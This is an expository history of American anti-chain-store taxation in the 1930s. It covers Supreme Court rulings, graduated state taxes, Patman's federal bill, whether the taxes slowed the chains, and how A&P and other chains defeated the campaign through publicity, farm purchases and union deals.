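In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Grosjean* (1937), the Court ruled four to three, with two justices absent, that Louisiana could count a chain's shops in other states when setting its fee. If a chain's advantages grew with each added shop, Roberts wrote, it was "hard to see how these advantages cease at the state boundary". He now also accepted that a state could openly use the tax to curb a business it thought harmful, not just to raise revenue. Four years earlier, only Brandeis had argued anything like this. The decision came during President Franklin Roosevelt's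 fight to add justices to the Court, when Roberts had begun voting to uphold New Deal laws, and Harper thinks the political climate may have influenced the opinion.

### Taxes on sales

Many campaigners preferred a tax on sales, because a licence fee cost little for a company like Sears, which sold a great deal from a few shops. Six states passed graduated sales taxes between 1930 and 1933. Kentucky's, the first, charged 0.05 percent on the first $400,000 of sales and rose in steps to 1 percent on sales above $1 million.

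This design drew opposition that the licence fee had not, because it also taxed department stores. The largest department store in Indianapolis paid $3 under Indiana's law, and by Harper's estimate it would have paid well over $70,000 at Kentucky's rates. Large downtown merchants fought the Kentucky tax, which also raised little money. In 1931 it brought in $88,656, partly because the chains had won court orders suspending their payments, and it cost $44,621 to collect.

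Vermont had the highest rate, 4 percent on sales above $2 million. A&P would have owed $71,150 on the 1932 sales of its 58 shops there. That was 2.331 percent of its sales in the state, almost the same as the company's profit margin of 2.337 percent. A&P got a court order too and never paid.

The Supreme Court struck down the Kentucky tax in *Stewart Dry Goods Co. v. Lewis*, a few weeks after the Standard Oil decision. Roberts wrote that two merchants with the same sales might earn very different profits, so a rate that rose with sales did not reliably match what a business could afford. He said Kentucky could use an income tax or a flat sales tax instead. He distinguished the licence fees because they taxed a particular way of doing business, while Kentucky had taxed every retailer, whether it had one shop or many.

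Cardozo, Brandeis and Harlan Stone dissented. They thought that larger sales normally went with a greater ability to pay, and that Kentucky had good reason to correct its older taxes. Kroger's property tax there came to 0.137 percent of its sales, while merchants selling less than $400,000 a year paid an average of 0.934 percent. The dissenters had the stronger argument about fairness. The Court forbade a tax based on sales while allowing one based on the number of shops, which is a worse guide to a firm's means, as the West Virginia figures for Sears and Standard Oil show.

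Anti-chain lawmakers concluded that courts might uphold a graduated sales tax if it applied only to chains, or if its rate depended on the number of shops. In 1935 Iowa and Florida combined such taxes with licence fees, and Harper calls the results by far the most severe chain taxes passed up to then.

Iowa exempted anyone with a single shop. Other owners paid a fee that reached $155 on each shop above 50, plus a tax on their total sales in the state. The sales tax rose through 27 bands, to 9 percent on sales between $8 million and $9 million and 10 percent on anything more. A&P sold about $8.5 million of goods in Iowa, so it would have owed roughly $431,000, against a profit of about $149,000.

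Florida charged every retailer, and both rates depended on the number of shops.

| Shops in Florida | Yearly fee per shop | Tax on sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 0.5% |
| 2 to 3 | $50 | 1% |
| 4 to 6 | $100 | 2% |
| 7 to 10 | $200 | 3% |
| 11 to 15 | $300 | 4% |
| Over 15 | $400 | 5% |

A chain paid its top rates on all its shops, so passing a threshold was very expensive. If each shop sold $59,000 of goods, a chain of 15 owed $39,900 and a chain of 16 owed $53,600. The sixteenth shop added $13,700 in tax, nearly a quarter of its sales. The 16-shop chain's total tax was 5.7 percent of its sales, close to the whole price gap between chains and independents.

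Neither sales tax survived in the courts as written. The Florida Supreme Court kept the licence fees but cut the sales tax to its lowest rate, half a percent, for all retailers. In *Valentine v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co.* (November 1936), the United States Supreme Court upheld a lower court's ruling against Iowa's sales tax without explanation, although Iowa had written the law to meet the objection in the Kentucky case. Harper rightly criticises this. The Court had already let a state tax chains out of business based on their number of shops, but it now restricted other ways of doing so. After *Valentine*, lawmakers who wanted to hurt the chains had to tax them by number of shops, the tax base that a chain could most easily shrink.

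### How many laws passed

Harper's appendix gives the number of state bills and laws for each year.

| Year | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1923–26 | 5 | 0 |
| 1927 | 13 | 3 |
| 1928 | 4 | 1 |
| 1929 | 62 | 3 |
| 1930 | 80 | 3 |
| 1931 | 175 | 3 |
| 1932 | 125 | 2 |
| 1933 | 225 | 13 |
| 1934 | 40 | 4 |
| 1935 | 163 | 9 |
| 1936 | 27 | 2 |
| 1937 | 97 | 8 |
| 1938 | 19 | 1 |
| 1939 | 99 | 4 |
| 1940 | 10 | 2 |
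| 1941 | 45 | 2 |

These add up to 1,189 bills and 60 laws, so about one bill in twenty passed. The totals vary partly because many legislatures did not hold a full session every year. Several of the 60 laws replaced earlier ones in the same state, and Wisconsin alone passed four.

Counts of the states that passed chain store taxes differ because they cover different years. Scroop's figure of 26 is for 1931 to 1937, and Harper's list has 26 states for those years. South Carolina, whose last chain tax dated from 1930, makes 27, and Utah, which passed its only one in 1941, makes 28. Far fewer states had a tax in force at any one time, because courts and legislatures kept removing them. For example, the Vermont Supreme Court struck down that state's tax in 1935, and Maine repealed its tax in 1937. Time reported after Long's death that 19 states had enacted graduated chain taxes.

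By the end of 1938 about 27 cities had also taxed chains, and 19 of those taxes were still in effect. Eight of the 19 were in North Carolina, where state law specifically allowed them. Elsewhere a city's power to tax chains was often doubtful. A Michigan court threw out Hamtramck's fee of up to $1,000 a shop because it thought such taxes were a matter for the state.

### Patman's "death sentence" bill

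Wright Patman wanted to confine each chain to one state. He first planned to do this through the antitrust laws, but dropped the idea because the courts would probably have found it unconstitutional and because a holding company could have reunited the separated businesses. In February 1938 he instead introduced a federal chain store tax, with 74 co-sponsors. He reintroduced it in 1939 and 1940.

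Like Louisiana's tax, the bill counted a chain's shops across the whole country. It set a fee that rose from $50 on the tenth shop to $1,000 on each shop above 500, then multiplied the total by the number of states in which the chain traded, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Woolworth, which had shops in all 49, would have paid $49,000 a year for each shop above 500. The bill exempted chains with fewer than ten shops or less than $250,000 in sales, voluntary chains, and filling stations that did not sell tyres. Chains would have had two years before the full tax applied.

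A&P had about 12,000 shops in 40 states, so it would have owed $40,000 for each shop above the five-hundredth. Its total bill would have been $471.6 million a year, about 52 times its 1938 net earnings of $9.1 million and some 45 percent of its 1929 sales. These figures come from the Institute of Distribution, which spoke for the chains, but the total follows from the tax schedule, since the 11,500 shops above the threshold alone account for $460 million.

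Patman said that the bill would leave local chains alone and cut A&P back to about 500 shops in one state. Harper shows that the bill was badly suited to confining chains within a state, because the burden still depended on the number of shops and had little to do with sales or profit. Endicott-Johnson, a shoe chain with 401 shops in four states, would have owed about $806,000, while G. R. Kinney, a shoe chain of similar size with 328 shops in 37 states, would have owed about $5.4 million. Sears had fewer than 500 shops, so it would have owed about $13 million against earnings of $23.4 million, and could have paid the tax and kept trading in 46 states.

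## Did the taxes slow the chains?

Congress never passed Patman's bill, so only the state and city taxes could have slowed the chains. The chains' share of retail sales stopped rising in the years when those taxes spread, and it was no higher in 1948 than in 1929. But the chains also lost market share in states that had no tax, and the courts blocked the harshest taxes. The taxes probably had a small effect on the chains overall, though most of the evidence for that is indirect.

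### The chains' share of sales

The Department of Commerce estimated the share of sales made by chains with four or more shops. Harper reprints its figures, in percent.

| Year | All retail trade | Food | Clothing | Drugs | Variety stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 18.5 | 82.9 |
| 1933 | 27.0 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 91.2 |
| 1935 | 24.5 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 90.8 |
| 1936 | 23.4 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 25.0 | 89.7 |
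| 1937 | 22.4 | 32.7 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 88.4 |
| 1938 | 23.3 | 32.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 | 87.6 |
| 1939 | 22.8 | 32.9 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 86.8 |
| 1940 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 31.1 | 26.0 | 86.5 |
| 1948 | 21.4 | 34.0 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 84.8 |

The chains' overall share rose by 5.5 points between 1929 and 1933, fell most of the way back by 1937 and then hardly moved. This was a sharp break with the rapid growth of the 1920s. The timing is consistent with the view that the taxes slowed the chains, since 45 of the 60 state chain tax laws date from 1933 or later.

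Between 1929 and 1940 the chains' share of all retailing rose by only 0.9 points, but their share rose more in the trades where campaigners had been most worried: 1.7 points in food, 2.9 in clothing, 3.6 in variety stores and 7.5 in drugs. Grocers and druggists had led the fight against the chains. In 1948 the chains' share was still higher than in 1929 in all four trades, although their share of all retailing was the same. The chains must therefore have lost share in other trades, or shoppers must have spent more of their money in trades where chains were weak. Harper points to a sharp increase in the number of independent filling stations, restaurants and bars, which most people did not think of as shops.

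### Other reasons why the growth stopped

The Depression explains much of the rise and fall in the chains' share of sales. According to census figures that Harper reprints, chain sales fell by 35 percent between 1929 and 1933, while independents' sales fell by 53 percent. Harper thinks chains did better partly because their cheaper shops appealed to people who had less to spend. Few independents closed, because a failed shopkeeper had little hope of finding a job, and some unemployed people opened shops in their front rooms. When incomes recovered, independents regained customers faster. Their sales rose by 36 percent between 1933 and 1935, compared with 19 percent for chains. A short, severe recession began in late 1937, and the chains' overall share rose by about a percentage point in 1938, although states had passed eight more chain tax laws in 1937. The share fell again as the economy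 recovered.

New limits on price cutting also hurt the chains, whose main attraction was low prices. From 1933 to 1935 the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency, let trade associations and government set price floors. Many states then passed fair trade laws that allowed minimum retail prices. Levinson argues in *Turning Crisis to Advantage* that governments responded to the Depression and both world wars with policies that had no direct link to retailing but that opponents could use against the chains. Most of these policies limited price competition and so sheltered less efficient shops. The limits on price cutting fit the timing of the chains' decline after 1933 about as well as the taxes do.

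The chains were also running out of places to grow. A&P had added few shops since 1925. A grocery chain that moved into a rival's territory risked a ruinous price war, and one that opened more shops in its own territory had to accept worse sites and compete with itself. By 1929 many of the larger cities had shops from only two of the leading grocery chains. Of the 211 largest cities with figures for 1942, 82 percent had shops from only one or two of the 20 biggest food chains, and none had shops from more than four. A&P's expansion had slowed before Indiana passed its tax in 1929 and well before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1931, so the taxes cannot have caused that part of the slowdown.

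Large employers faced new labour costs at the same time. The Social Security Act of 1935 added payroll taxes, and the Wagner Act of the same year helped unions organise chain workers. A family running a shop without hired help avoided both. Chains were also still paying for bad sites taken on in the boom. Managers were slow to close a losing shop, partly because investors might take it as a sign of trouble. When an independent failed, other independents did not bear the loss.

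The war explains part of the 1948 figure. Goods were scarce and customers had money, so price cutting almost disappeared and independents did noticeably better than chains. Inflation also made a yearly fee of a few hundred dollars trivial. Hollander (1979), in *Large vs. small retailers in the USA*, argues that the postwar balance between large and small retailers depended mostly on laws and policies that affected it indirectly, such as subsidies for suburban highways and the Federal Trade Commission's leniency toward chain mergers.

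The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses, instead credits the Robinson-Patman Act with slowing the chains. It says that independents made more than half of grocery sales from the 1930s until the government stopped enforcing the Act in the early 1980s. But the chains' share of food sales had already fallen by more than three percentage points between 1933 and 1935, before Congress passed the Act in 1936.

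### Taxed and untaxed states

Comparing states is a better test than looking at the national trend, because the Depression, the federal laws and the war affected every state, while the taxes affected only some. Harper reports that between 1933 and 1935 the chains' share of sales fell everywhere except Colorado, Maine, Vermont and the District of Columbia. It fell in all 23 states that, according to his list of state laws, had passed no chain store tax by the end of 1935. Colorado, Maine and Vermont had each passed one in 1933 or 1934.

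This means that something other than state taxes was pushing the chains' share down across the country. It does not mean that the taxes helped the chains. Vermont's sales tax, for example, collected nothing from A&P, its obvious target. The comparison shows only the direction of the change, so the taxes may still have had a modest effect, with the share falling further in taxed states than in the others.

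Economists have written little about the taxes. Ross's article *Store Wars* (1986) covers the chain tax movement, but the economists who have cited it have mostly studied other subjects. Basker and colleagues, for example, asked which grocers survived the Depression in one city. No later study appears to have compared chains in taxed and untaxed states, or in counties on either side of a state border.

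Michigan's tax study staff reviewed the state's chain store tax in the 1950s and judged it harshly. The tax, which dated from 1933, ranged from $10 a shop for small chains to $250 a shop for chains with more than 25 shops. The *Resume of the Staff Report on Chain Store Taxes* (Citizens Research Council of Michigan, 1958) shows that it raised less than $500,000 a year, about 0.06 percent of Michigan's tax revenue. At the top rate, 2,000 shops would have paid $500,000. Of the chains that paid the tax, 81 percent had only two or three shops.

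The staff concluded that the tax was too light to curb the chains, and thought it probably weighed more on a local chain with many small shops in Michigan than on the big national chains it was meant to restrain. They based this on the size of the fees and did not count chain shops before and after the tax began. By the 1950s inflation had also made the fees much lighter than in 1933, so the finding is weaker evidence about the 1930s.

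### Fewer and larger shops

In the 1930s, chains could reduce a tax on the number of shops by replacing small shops with fewer supermarkets, which were large self-service food shops with low margins.

In 1939, the 40 food chains with more than 100 shops each sold an average of about $68,000 of goods per shop. In 1940 the country had about 6,171 supermarkets with total sales of at least $2 billion, or an average of more than $320,000 each. A chain could therefore replace about five ordinary shops with one supermarket selling $340,000 of goods. The table shows how much tax that would have saved at two of the top rates.

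| Top fee per shop | Five ordinary shops | One supermarket | Saving as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, $250 | $1,250 | $250 | 0.3% |
| Louisiana, $550 | $2,750 | $550 | 0.6% |

Louisiana's fee gave a grocer with a net margin of about 2 percent a real reason to merge shops, but most state fees gave a much weaker one.

Supermarkets would have spread without any tax. Modern ones first appeared in eastern cities in the early 1930s. Their owners took over abandoned warehouses, bought stock from distressed sellers and sold it at tiny margins. Wholesalers secretly financed many of them. In New Jersey, which never passed a chain tax, chains and independents both urged wholesalers not to supply the new markets and newspapers not to carry their advertisements.

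The established chains began opening supermarkets hesitantly in the late 1930s, with A&P in the lead, and still owned only about 1,200 in 1940. The firms that started the shift to supermarkets had few shops and owed little or no chain tax, so they weren't trying to avoid it. Basker and colleagues found that in Washington, DC, "combination" shops survived better, which was an early sign of the same shift, and the District does not appear among the places that taxed chains.

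Supermarkets at first took customers from the chains' small shops and held down the chains' share of food sales. Later, when the chains opened their own supermarkets, they closed many small shops and kept much of the trade. The number of chain shops fell by 14 percent between 1929 and 1935, which campaigners could present as progress, but fewer shops did not mean smaller companies. A tax could have sped up the closures, especially of shops that barely made a profit, because a shop that earned $200 a year would lose money once the state charged $250 for it.

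### Leased filling stations

Oil companies could escape the tax by giving up their shops on paper, an arrangement that became known as the "Iowa plan" after Iowa's severe tax of 1935.

An oil company that ran 60 stations in Iowa owed a licence fee on each one and a tax on its sales. If it leased each station to its manager, the company no longer had any stations to be taxed on, and the new dealers were exempt because each had only one shop. The company still supplied the petrol, and short leases let it keep close control over the dealers.

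Harper calls this the most considerable alleged consequence of the chain taxes, but he doubts that the taxes caused it. Companies had started leasing stations before Iowa passed its law, and the practice spread nationwide although only a handful of states applied chain taxes to filling stations. Leasing also let companies avoid Social Security taxes and union trouble, and they found that dealers worked harder for themselves than they had as managers. These reasons applied in every state, so they explain a national trend better than a few state taxes can.

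Harper's evidence does not rule out a stronger effect where the tax was heavy. West Virginia's fee, for example, was a far heavier burden on Standard Oil of New Jersey than on A&P. The state also counted stations that agents ran for the company, so Standard Oil could have avoided the fee on them only by separating from them more fully. Standard Oil alone had 1,046 outlets in the state in the early 1930s, but by 1939 the 12 filling-station chains with more than 100 stations each had only 3,865 in total nationwide.

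Leasing also lowered the chains' measured share of sales, because a leased station normally counted as an independent business. The same companies still supplied the fuel and kept much of the control, so some of the independents' gains in the 1930s came only from reclassifying stations.

### Independents that copied the chains

Many independents competed with the chains by joining a voluntary chain. The largest, the Independent Grocers' Alliance (IGA), began in 1926 and was mostly the work of J. Frank Grimes. By 1930 it linked 8,500 retailers with 44 wholesalers in 33 states.

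The IGA's Chicago office handled about 70 percent of its member wholesalers' purchases and got quantity discounts that a small wholesaler could not. It sent advisers to help grocers remodel their shops, which shared the same blue and ivory colours. By 1939 there were 521 voluntary chains with about 81,000 members. About 25,000 other grocers belonged to retailer cooperatives, in which shopkeepers pooled their buying without a wholesaler in charge.

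The chain taxes applied to almost none of these groups because the shops had separate owners, a distinction the Supreme Court accepted in *Liggett v. Lee*. This gave a grocer who wanted to grow a reason to join a group rather than buy a second or third shop, and steep tax rates strengthened that reason.

Voluntary chains grew fastest from about 1925 to 1933, however, and levelled off just as most of the taxes arrived. Grocers joined mainly to match the chains' prices. Few groups matched the costs of the biggest chains, partly because members insisted on running their shops as they liked, but Harper thinks the groups narrowed the gap. They also made independent shops look modern, which he believes mattered almost as much to customers.

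These groups helped independents keep their customers by making the shops more competitive. Other shopkeepers survived by doing what the chains did badly, such as opening at odd hours, serving immigrant neighbourhoods or offering personal service. Family shops with no hired staff could also live on sales too low for any chain.

### The severe tax that no state collected

The taxes most likely to hurt the chains barely operated, which is the largest limit on the evidence. Courts struck down or cut back the steep sales taxes in Kentucky, Iowa, Florida and Vermont. Harper concludes that no "severely restrictive" tax ever came into effect in any state. By 1940 only fairly modest taxes remained, and he calls their effect on the size of the chains before then "undoubtedly very limited".

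Harper's judgement carries weight because he followed each law through the legislatures and courts. But he wrote a political history that mostly leaves aside the economics of competition between chains and independents. He himself lists the taxes among the things that held the chains back in the later 1930s. His conclusion is best read as an informed historian's opinion about the size of the effect.

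Two states were partial exceptions to his rule. Louisiana's top fee, which the Supreme Court let stand, could take more than half of an average chain shop's profit, and West Virginia's fee for filling stations was also heavy. If a chain tax changed how companies behaved anywhere, it probably did so in these two states. A finding that the average state tax had little effect would not show that these two taxes had little effect.

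Some European governments went further than any American state by restricting new shops directly. After 1936, Belgium's "padlock" laws virtually stopped large retailers from expanding outside its 15 biggest cities, according to Harper. But this is little help in judging how much a tax would have shrunk a chain that already had thousands of shops, because most of continental Europe had few chains to begin with.

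### How to measure the effect

The clearest study would compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where one state taxed chains and the other did not. Such counties usually had similar customers, suppliers and economic conditions. The study could compare Louisiana, which passed its heavy tax in 1934, with neighbouring Arkansas, which does not appear on Harper's list of states that taxed chains. The Censuses of 1929, 1933, 1935 and 1939 cover years before and after the law.

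Suppose that between 1933 and 1939 the chains' share of sales fell by four points on the Louisiana side of the border and by three points on the Arkansas side. Both sides went through the same recovery, so the estimated effect of the tax would be the one-point difference. A researcher would also want to check that the chains' share had followed the same trend on both sides before 1934, since legislators may have passed taxes where independents were already in unusual trouble.

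Comparing counties on either side of the border could overstate the tax's effect. If A&P closed a Louisiana shop and opened another a mile away in Arkansas, the comparison would count the move twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other. Looking at counties a little farther from the border would help show whether this had happened. The researcher would also need to know which companies had paid the tax, because courts had suspended many of the bills.

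A second test compares two chains within Louisiana. The 1934 law cut the yearly tax bill of the local chain H. G. Hill by about three-quarters and roughly quadrupled A&P's. Both companies sold groceries to the same kinds of customers during the same recovery. If the tax mattered, A&P should have closed or merged more of its Louisiana shops than Hill did, and more than it did in Arkansas.

The study should measure prices and sales as well as the number of shops, because a chain could close half its shops and sell as much as before. The effect would probably be small. If A&P had passed all of Louisiana's top fee on to customers, a price advantage of 7 percent would have shrunk to about 6. The chains' national share rose by 5.5 points and then fell by 4.6 between 1929 and 1937, so such a small effect would be very hard to see without a close comparison.

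## How did the chains defeat the campaign?

The chains began to win when they stopped threatening to close shops and started looking for allies. From 1935 they hired publicity firms, bought up farmers' surplus crops and made agreements with trade unions. California's voters rejected a chain store tax in 1936, and Patman's federal tax failed in a House subcommittee in 1940. The chains' campaign probably decided the California vote, but it mattered less in Congress, where Patman was already losing support before A&P began opposing the tax.

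### From threats to public relations

In 1935 John Hartford of A&P declared that the public had every right to tax his company out of business. "We will shut up shop", he said, and he promised not to spend a penny fighting the taxes. But A&P had fought them in court for years, and Harper thinks Hartford never expected to have to close.

The chains could no longer rely on the courts after the Standard Oil case of January 1935, in which the Supreme Court let states set their fees as high as they liked, so they had to win over voters and legislators. Some executives still preferred threats. In early 1936 Hartford and others suggested that they might lease or sell their shops to the managers and become wholesalers, which would avoid the taxes and take trade from the wholesalers who had asked for those taxes. Safeway carried out part of this threat in California, where its wholesale division recruited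 hundreds of independent grocers as customers.

In 1937 A&P and the American Stores Company closed 150 shops in Philadelphia, a few days before Pennsylvania's governor signed a tax with a top fee of $500 a shop. American Stores' profit per shop had fallen from $4,890 in 1926 to $692, so the top fee would have taken most of it. Harper thinks the tax sped up American Stores' move to larger shops. The closures did not stop the governor from signing the tax, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down two years later.

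### The California referendum

California's legislature passed a chain store tax in 1935 that charged $500 a year for each shop above the ninth. The state had never been a stronghold of the movement, but its politics were unusually turbulent. The novelist Upton Sinclair had run strongly for governor in 1934 on a plan to put the unemployed to work on state-run farms and in factories. The 24 supporters he brought into the lower house helped pass the tax. The chains collected enough signatures to force a referendum, held in November 1936. Patman called it "the battle of the century" because both sides expected other states to follow California.

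The chains spent $1,137,876 on their campaign, led by Safeway, which had 1,336 shops in the state. According to Harper, their opponents, the independents' Anti-Monopoly League, had a fund of nearly $80,000, about a fourteenth as much. The League also lost merchants' trust when newspapers publicised a claim that its chief fundraiser worked on a 40 percent commission.

The chains hired the advertising agency Lord & Thomas. The Counter's *The wild story of how America almost banned chain grocery stores* (2019) describes how Lord & Thomas split up the tax's supporters one group at a time. The agency began with farmers, many of whom blamed the chains for low crop prices, and interviewed four thousand of them about their complaints. When California's peach growers faced a glut in the spring of 1936, grocery chains across the country bought the surplus at a price that gave the growers a profit,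 and sold it with heavy advertising. Chain executives then met farm leaders in New York and promised to stop demanding brokerage payments from farmers and to stop selling farm products below cost to draw in customers. Before the vote, the chains ran similar sales of beef, dried fruit and avocados.

The chains' slogan for shoppers was "22 Is A Tax On You", after the measure's number on the ballot. They predicted that prices would rise by 10 percent, which was greatly exaggerated. A $500 fee came to about 0.8 percent of the average American chain shop's sales, so even if the chains had passed on the whole fee, prices would have risen by less than a tenth of the predicted amount.

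The chains' advertisements attacked "grasping wholesalers", not the shopkeepers. They also pictured "Grandma" See, an 82-year-old widow whose candy business had grown to 30 shops, beside the question "Do You Want To Put Me Out Of Business?" The League resented this but had no good reply. The tax reached its top rate at the tenth shop, so small local chains had as much reason to oppose it as the big ones.

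Several groups that might have helped the League stayed out or changed sides. The followers of Francis Townsend, who wanted a $200 monthly pension for everyone over 60, were the largest popular movement in the state, and Safeway became the biggest advertiser in their newspaper. Townsend took no public position on the tax. What remained of Sinclair's movement turned against the tax, partly on the theory that the state could take over a few large companies more easily than many small ones. Many grocers and druggists were busy enforcing California's new minimum-price laws with the chains' help.

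The tax lost by 1,369,778 votes to 1,067,443, or 56.2 percent to 43.8, according to the official ballot summary, *Retail Store License* (1936). Only San Francisco voted to keep it, and the rural counties where farmers dominated opposed it most heavily. In August a poll taken for the chains had found 42 percent in favour, 28 percent against and 30 percent undecided, or 60 percent support among people with an opinion. The chains' publicists had an interest in exaggerating the tax's early support, but George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion also found 61 percent support on the Pacific coast that month for special taxes on chains. A fall from about 60 percent to 44 in three months is good evidence that the campaign changed the result.

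In November 1938 the chains ran a campaign in Colorado modelled on their California one, but voters kept the state's tax by more than twice the margin that had enacted it in 1934. The chains allegedly spent $7.52 for each vote they won, compared with about 83 cents in California. Colorado's tax was milder than California's, with a top fee of $300, and its revenue went to old-age pensions, so pensioners as well as shopkeepers had a reason to defend it.

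### A&P joins the fight

A&P did not campaign publicly until the autumn of 1938, when it printed a statement of policy in nearly every American newspaper. By then Patman had introduced a federal bill whose fees would have come to many times A&P's profits, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1937 that Louisiana could charge A&P more than local chains, and Camden, New Jersey, had begun to tax supermarkets $10,000 each. Harper thinks the most important reason for the change may have been low morale at A&P, where Hartford believed constant attacks had made employees almost ashamed of their work.

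A&P hired Carl Byoir, a publicist who had already helped it defeat a proposed tax in Brooklyn without the press noticing the company's part. Byoir set up a National Consumers' Tax Commission, which organised women's groups across the country to study "discriminatory taxation" and send resolutions to their local papers. A&P admitted giving it money but hid the fact that Byoir ran it. Some of the groups existed only on paper, and others consisted of chain managers' wives. Leaders of the druggists and grocers complained loudly about such fronts, but Congress paid little attention.

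### Why the retail unions changed sides

A&P had resisted unions for decades. When strikers stopped deliveries to its Cleveland shops in 1934, it closed all 293 and dismissed 2,200 workers, according to The Counter. But in 1938 and 1939 it signed contracts with unions in the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's main union federation. Pat Gorman, the meat cutters' president, negotiated with Byoir instead of an A&P executive. By the spring of 1940 his union included 6,300 of the company's 9,400 meat cutters.

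Harper concludes that A&P gave way mainly to gain allies against Patman's bill, and both sides openly discussed the deal as an exchange. The company had other reasons, since its main competitors were already signing union contracts and federal law now protected organising.

The retail unions had tried to stay neutral, since they had members in both chains and independent shops. Pay was one reason to prefer the chains. In 1933 chains paid an average of $1,079 a year, 14 percent more than the $945 paid by independents. This evidence is shaky, because the Federal Trade Commission's 1931 wage survey had found that independents paid more. The two comparisons cover different years and may cover different kinds of workers. Matthew Speedie, vice-president of the retail clerks' union, nevertheless told Congress that Patman's bill would push his members into shops that generally paid less for longer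 hours.

Unions could also organise chains far more easily than independent shops, where they had to recruit a few workers at a time. One agreement with a chain could bring in thousands of members, even in the South, where unions had never established themselves among independents. Both retail unions had been close to collapse in 1933. In 1940 chain workers became a majority of the meat cutters' retail members for the first time.

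Chains also offered better prospects of promotion, because a company with hundreds of shops needed managers and superintendents, and a family shop rarely did. The campaigners' complaint that chains turned owners into clerks meant little to people who were already clerks. Speedie thought the real threat to decent shops came from "mama-papa" stores, which used unpaid family labour and stayed open late, and he wanted the government to license those stores.

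Harry Bates, president of the bricklayers' union, thought the chains were using the AFL. At the AFL's 1939 convention and in his union's journal, he accused some AFL officials of working with the chains' lobbyists to get state federations to oppose Patman's bill. He pointed out that the building unions in New York still listed A&P as an unfair employer, and that Byoir's man in Washington also advised several AFL unions on publicity. He warned that A&P could take back these contracts once the political danger had passed, because workers had not won them by organising. He added that the chains were replacing independent shops with stores that needed fewer workers.

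Bates failed to win the convention's support for the bill, but the row kept the AFL from formally opposing it. Nobody put his case to the congressional committee, which heard only from union leaders who sided with the chains. His prediction about the contracts was wrong, since the unions became strong at A&P. His complaint about how the unions had won them was fairer, because Harper notes that some employees joined against their wishes.

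### What the polls found

Most Americans supported special taxes on chain stores but opposed banning them. In May 1937 Gallup found that 56 percent of adults wanted chains in their state to pay special taxes and 32 percent did not. Earlier that month, 30 percent had favoured banning chains from their state and 60 percent had opposed it. In the tax poll, 65 percent also said big business was good for the country.

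*Fortune* compared its surveys of January 1937 and February 1939 and concluded that public opinion had suddenly turned against Patman. Harper calls the comparison misleading, because support for some extra tax on chains had fallen only from 48.7 to 43.6 percent. In the later survey, 6.3 percent wanted to tax or legislate the chains out of existence. Gallup's figures also changed little. Among people with an opinion, support for special taxes was 69 percent in August 1936, 63 percent in mid-1937 and 65 percent in January 1938.

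These polls show that Patman was asking for much more than the public wanted, not that the chains' publicity turned the country against chain store taxes. A modest state tax might still have won a national vote in 1939, but Patman's bill would have destroyed A&P.

### The 1940 hearings

A subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee finally heard the bill in the spring of 1940. Its chairman, John McCormack, told Patman that Congress had granted the hearings "for you personally". The committee had set aside the first day for Patman's side, but only about 25 of the 250 people in the room opposed the chains. A&P spent tens of thousands of dollars to bring witnesses to Washington, and Byoir's firm helped write some of their statements. The group coordinating support for the bill had raised only about $4,000, according to its president.

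Patman claimed that the chains had cost farmers $3 billion in 1939 and put seven or eight million people out of work. The farm organisations disagreed, and their speakers repeatedly praised the chains for buying surplus crops. Only one small group, which claimed to represent Louisiana strawberry growers, supported him. Patman also showed the committee charts that linked the chains to New York banks, but Frank Crowther, a New York Republican, complained that he had "dragged that old Wall street bugaboo out". Harper adds that railways, insurers and manufacturers had similar owners, so the charts gave no reason to single out the chains.

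The independents' witnesses described secret discounts, short weight and unfair brokerage payments. Committee members asked why existing laws could not deal with these abuses. The question was hard to answer because much of the evidence against A&P came from the Federal Trade Commission's own proceedings against the company. The independents were left with only the argument that local people should control local trade, even if chains were more efficient. The committee had some sympathy with this argument but thought states could act on it if they wished.

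Patman offered to halve the tax rates. He also proposed to wait seven years before multiplying a chain's tax by the number of states, if the chain opened no new shops. "Freezing" the chains at their current size interested the committee, but his side never made clear whether the freeze would be permanent or only a delay before the chains had to break up.

On 17 June 1940 the subcommittee voted four to three to recommend no further action. The bill had less support than the close vote suggests, because the three Republicans who voted against the four Democrats had shown no sympathy for it. Harper suspects they were happy to let the Democrats take the blame. By then Germany had overrun much of western Europe, and the full committee was busy finding money for defence.

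### Did the alliances decide the outcome?

Ingram and Rao tested what led states to repeal their chain store taxes, using a statistical model with 649 observations. Farm cooperatives and Supreme Court rulings helped predict repeal, but the number of stores did not. This suggests that the chains were right to court organised farmers. But farmers had generally been friendly to chains before the peach purchases, so it is hard to tell from the model whether the chains won them over. The model also explains only the repeal of state taxes, not the defeat of Patman's bill.

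Harper thinks A&P's campaign against Patman's bill was probably unnecessary because the bill was already doomed. Trade had recovered, and the chains were no longer taking customers from independents. Druggists had won their fair trade laws and needed the chains' cooperation to maintain minimum prices. When the hardware dealers' association polled its members on the bill, 8,678 refused to support it and 1,948 agreed to. Of the 75 congressmen who had sponsored it in 1938, 32 did not return after that year's elections. Harper also says the unions had little influence, if any, on the bill's defeat.

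The Counter gives lobbying more credit and says the bill had looked likely to pass in late 1939, when Patman claimed 150 supporters in the House. Harper found little evidence for that number. The bill had no hearing in 1938 or 1939, and the full House never voted on it. Harper's account fits these facts better, though the chains' campaign may still have sped the bill's decline.

In 1939 John Hartford also lent $200,000 to President Roosevelt's son Elliott, who wanted to buy radio stations, and got only $4,000 back. According to *The Big Store*, the Washington Examiner's review of Levinson's history of A&P, the president assured Hartford by telephone that the investment was sound. A later inquiry found no evidence that the Roosevelts had done anything for the chains in return. The president never endorsed Patman's bill, and two of his departments condemned it, but support for it was fading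 before the loan.

### What victory cost A&P

In 1942 the Department of Justice began more than a decade of litigation against A&P. The case covered Byoir's political work as well as the company's business methods, and it took up many of the complaints independents had made at the 1940 hearings. The government brought criminal charges and won, according to Leigh Bureau's *The Great A&P*, which is publicity for Levinson's book. A consent decree, or court-enforced settlement, ended the litigation in 1954. It left A&P intact except for its produce business, the Atlantic Commission Company.

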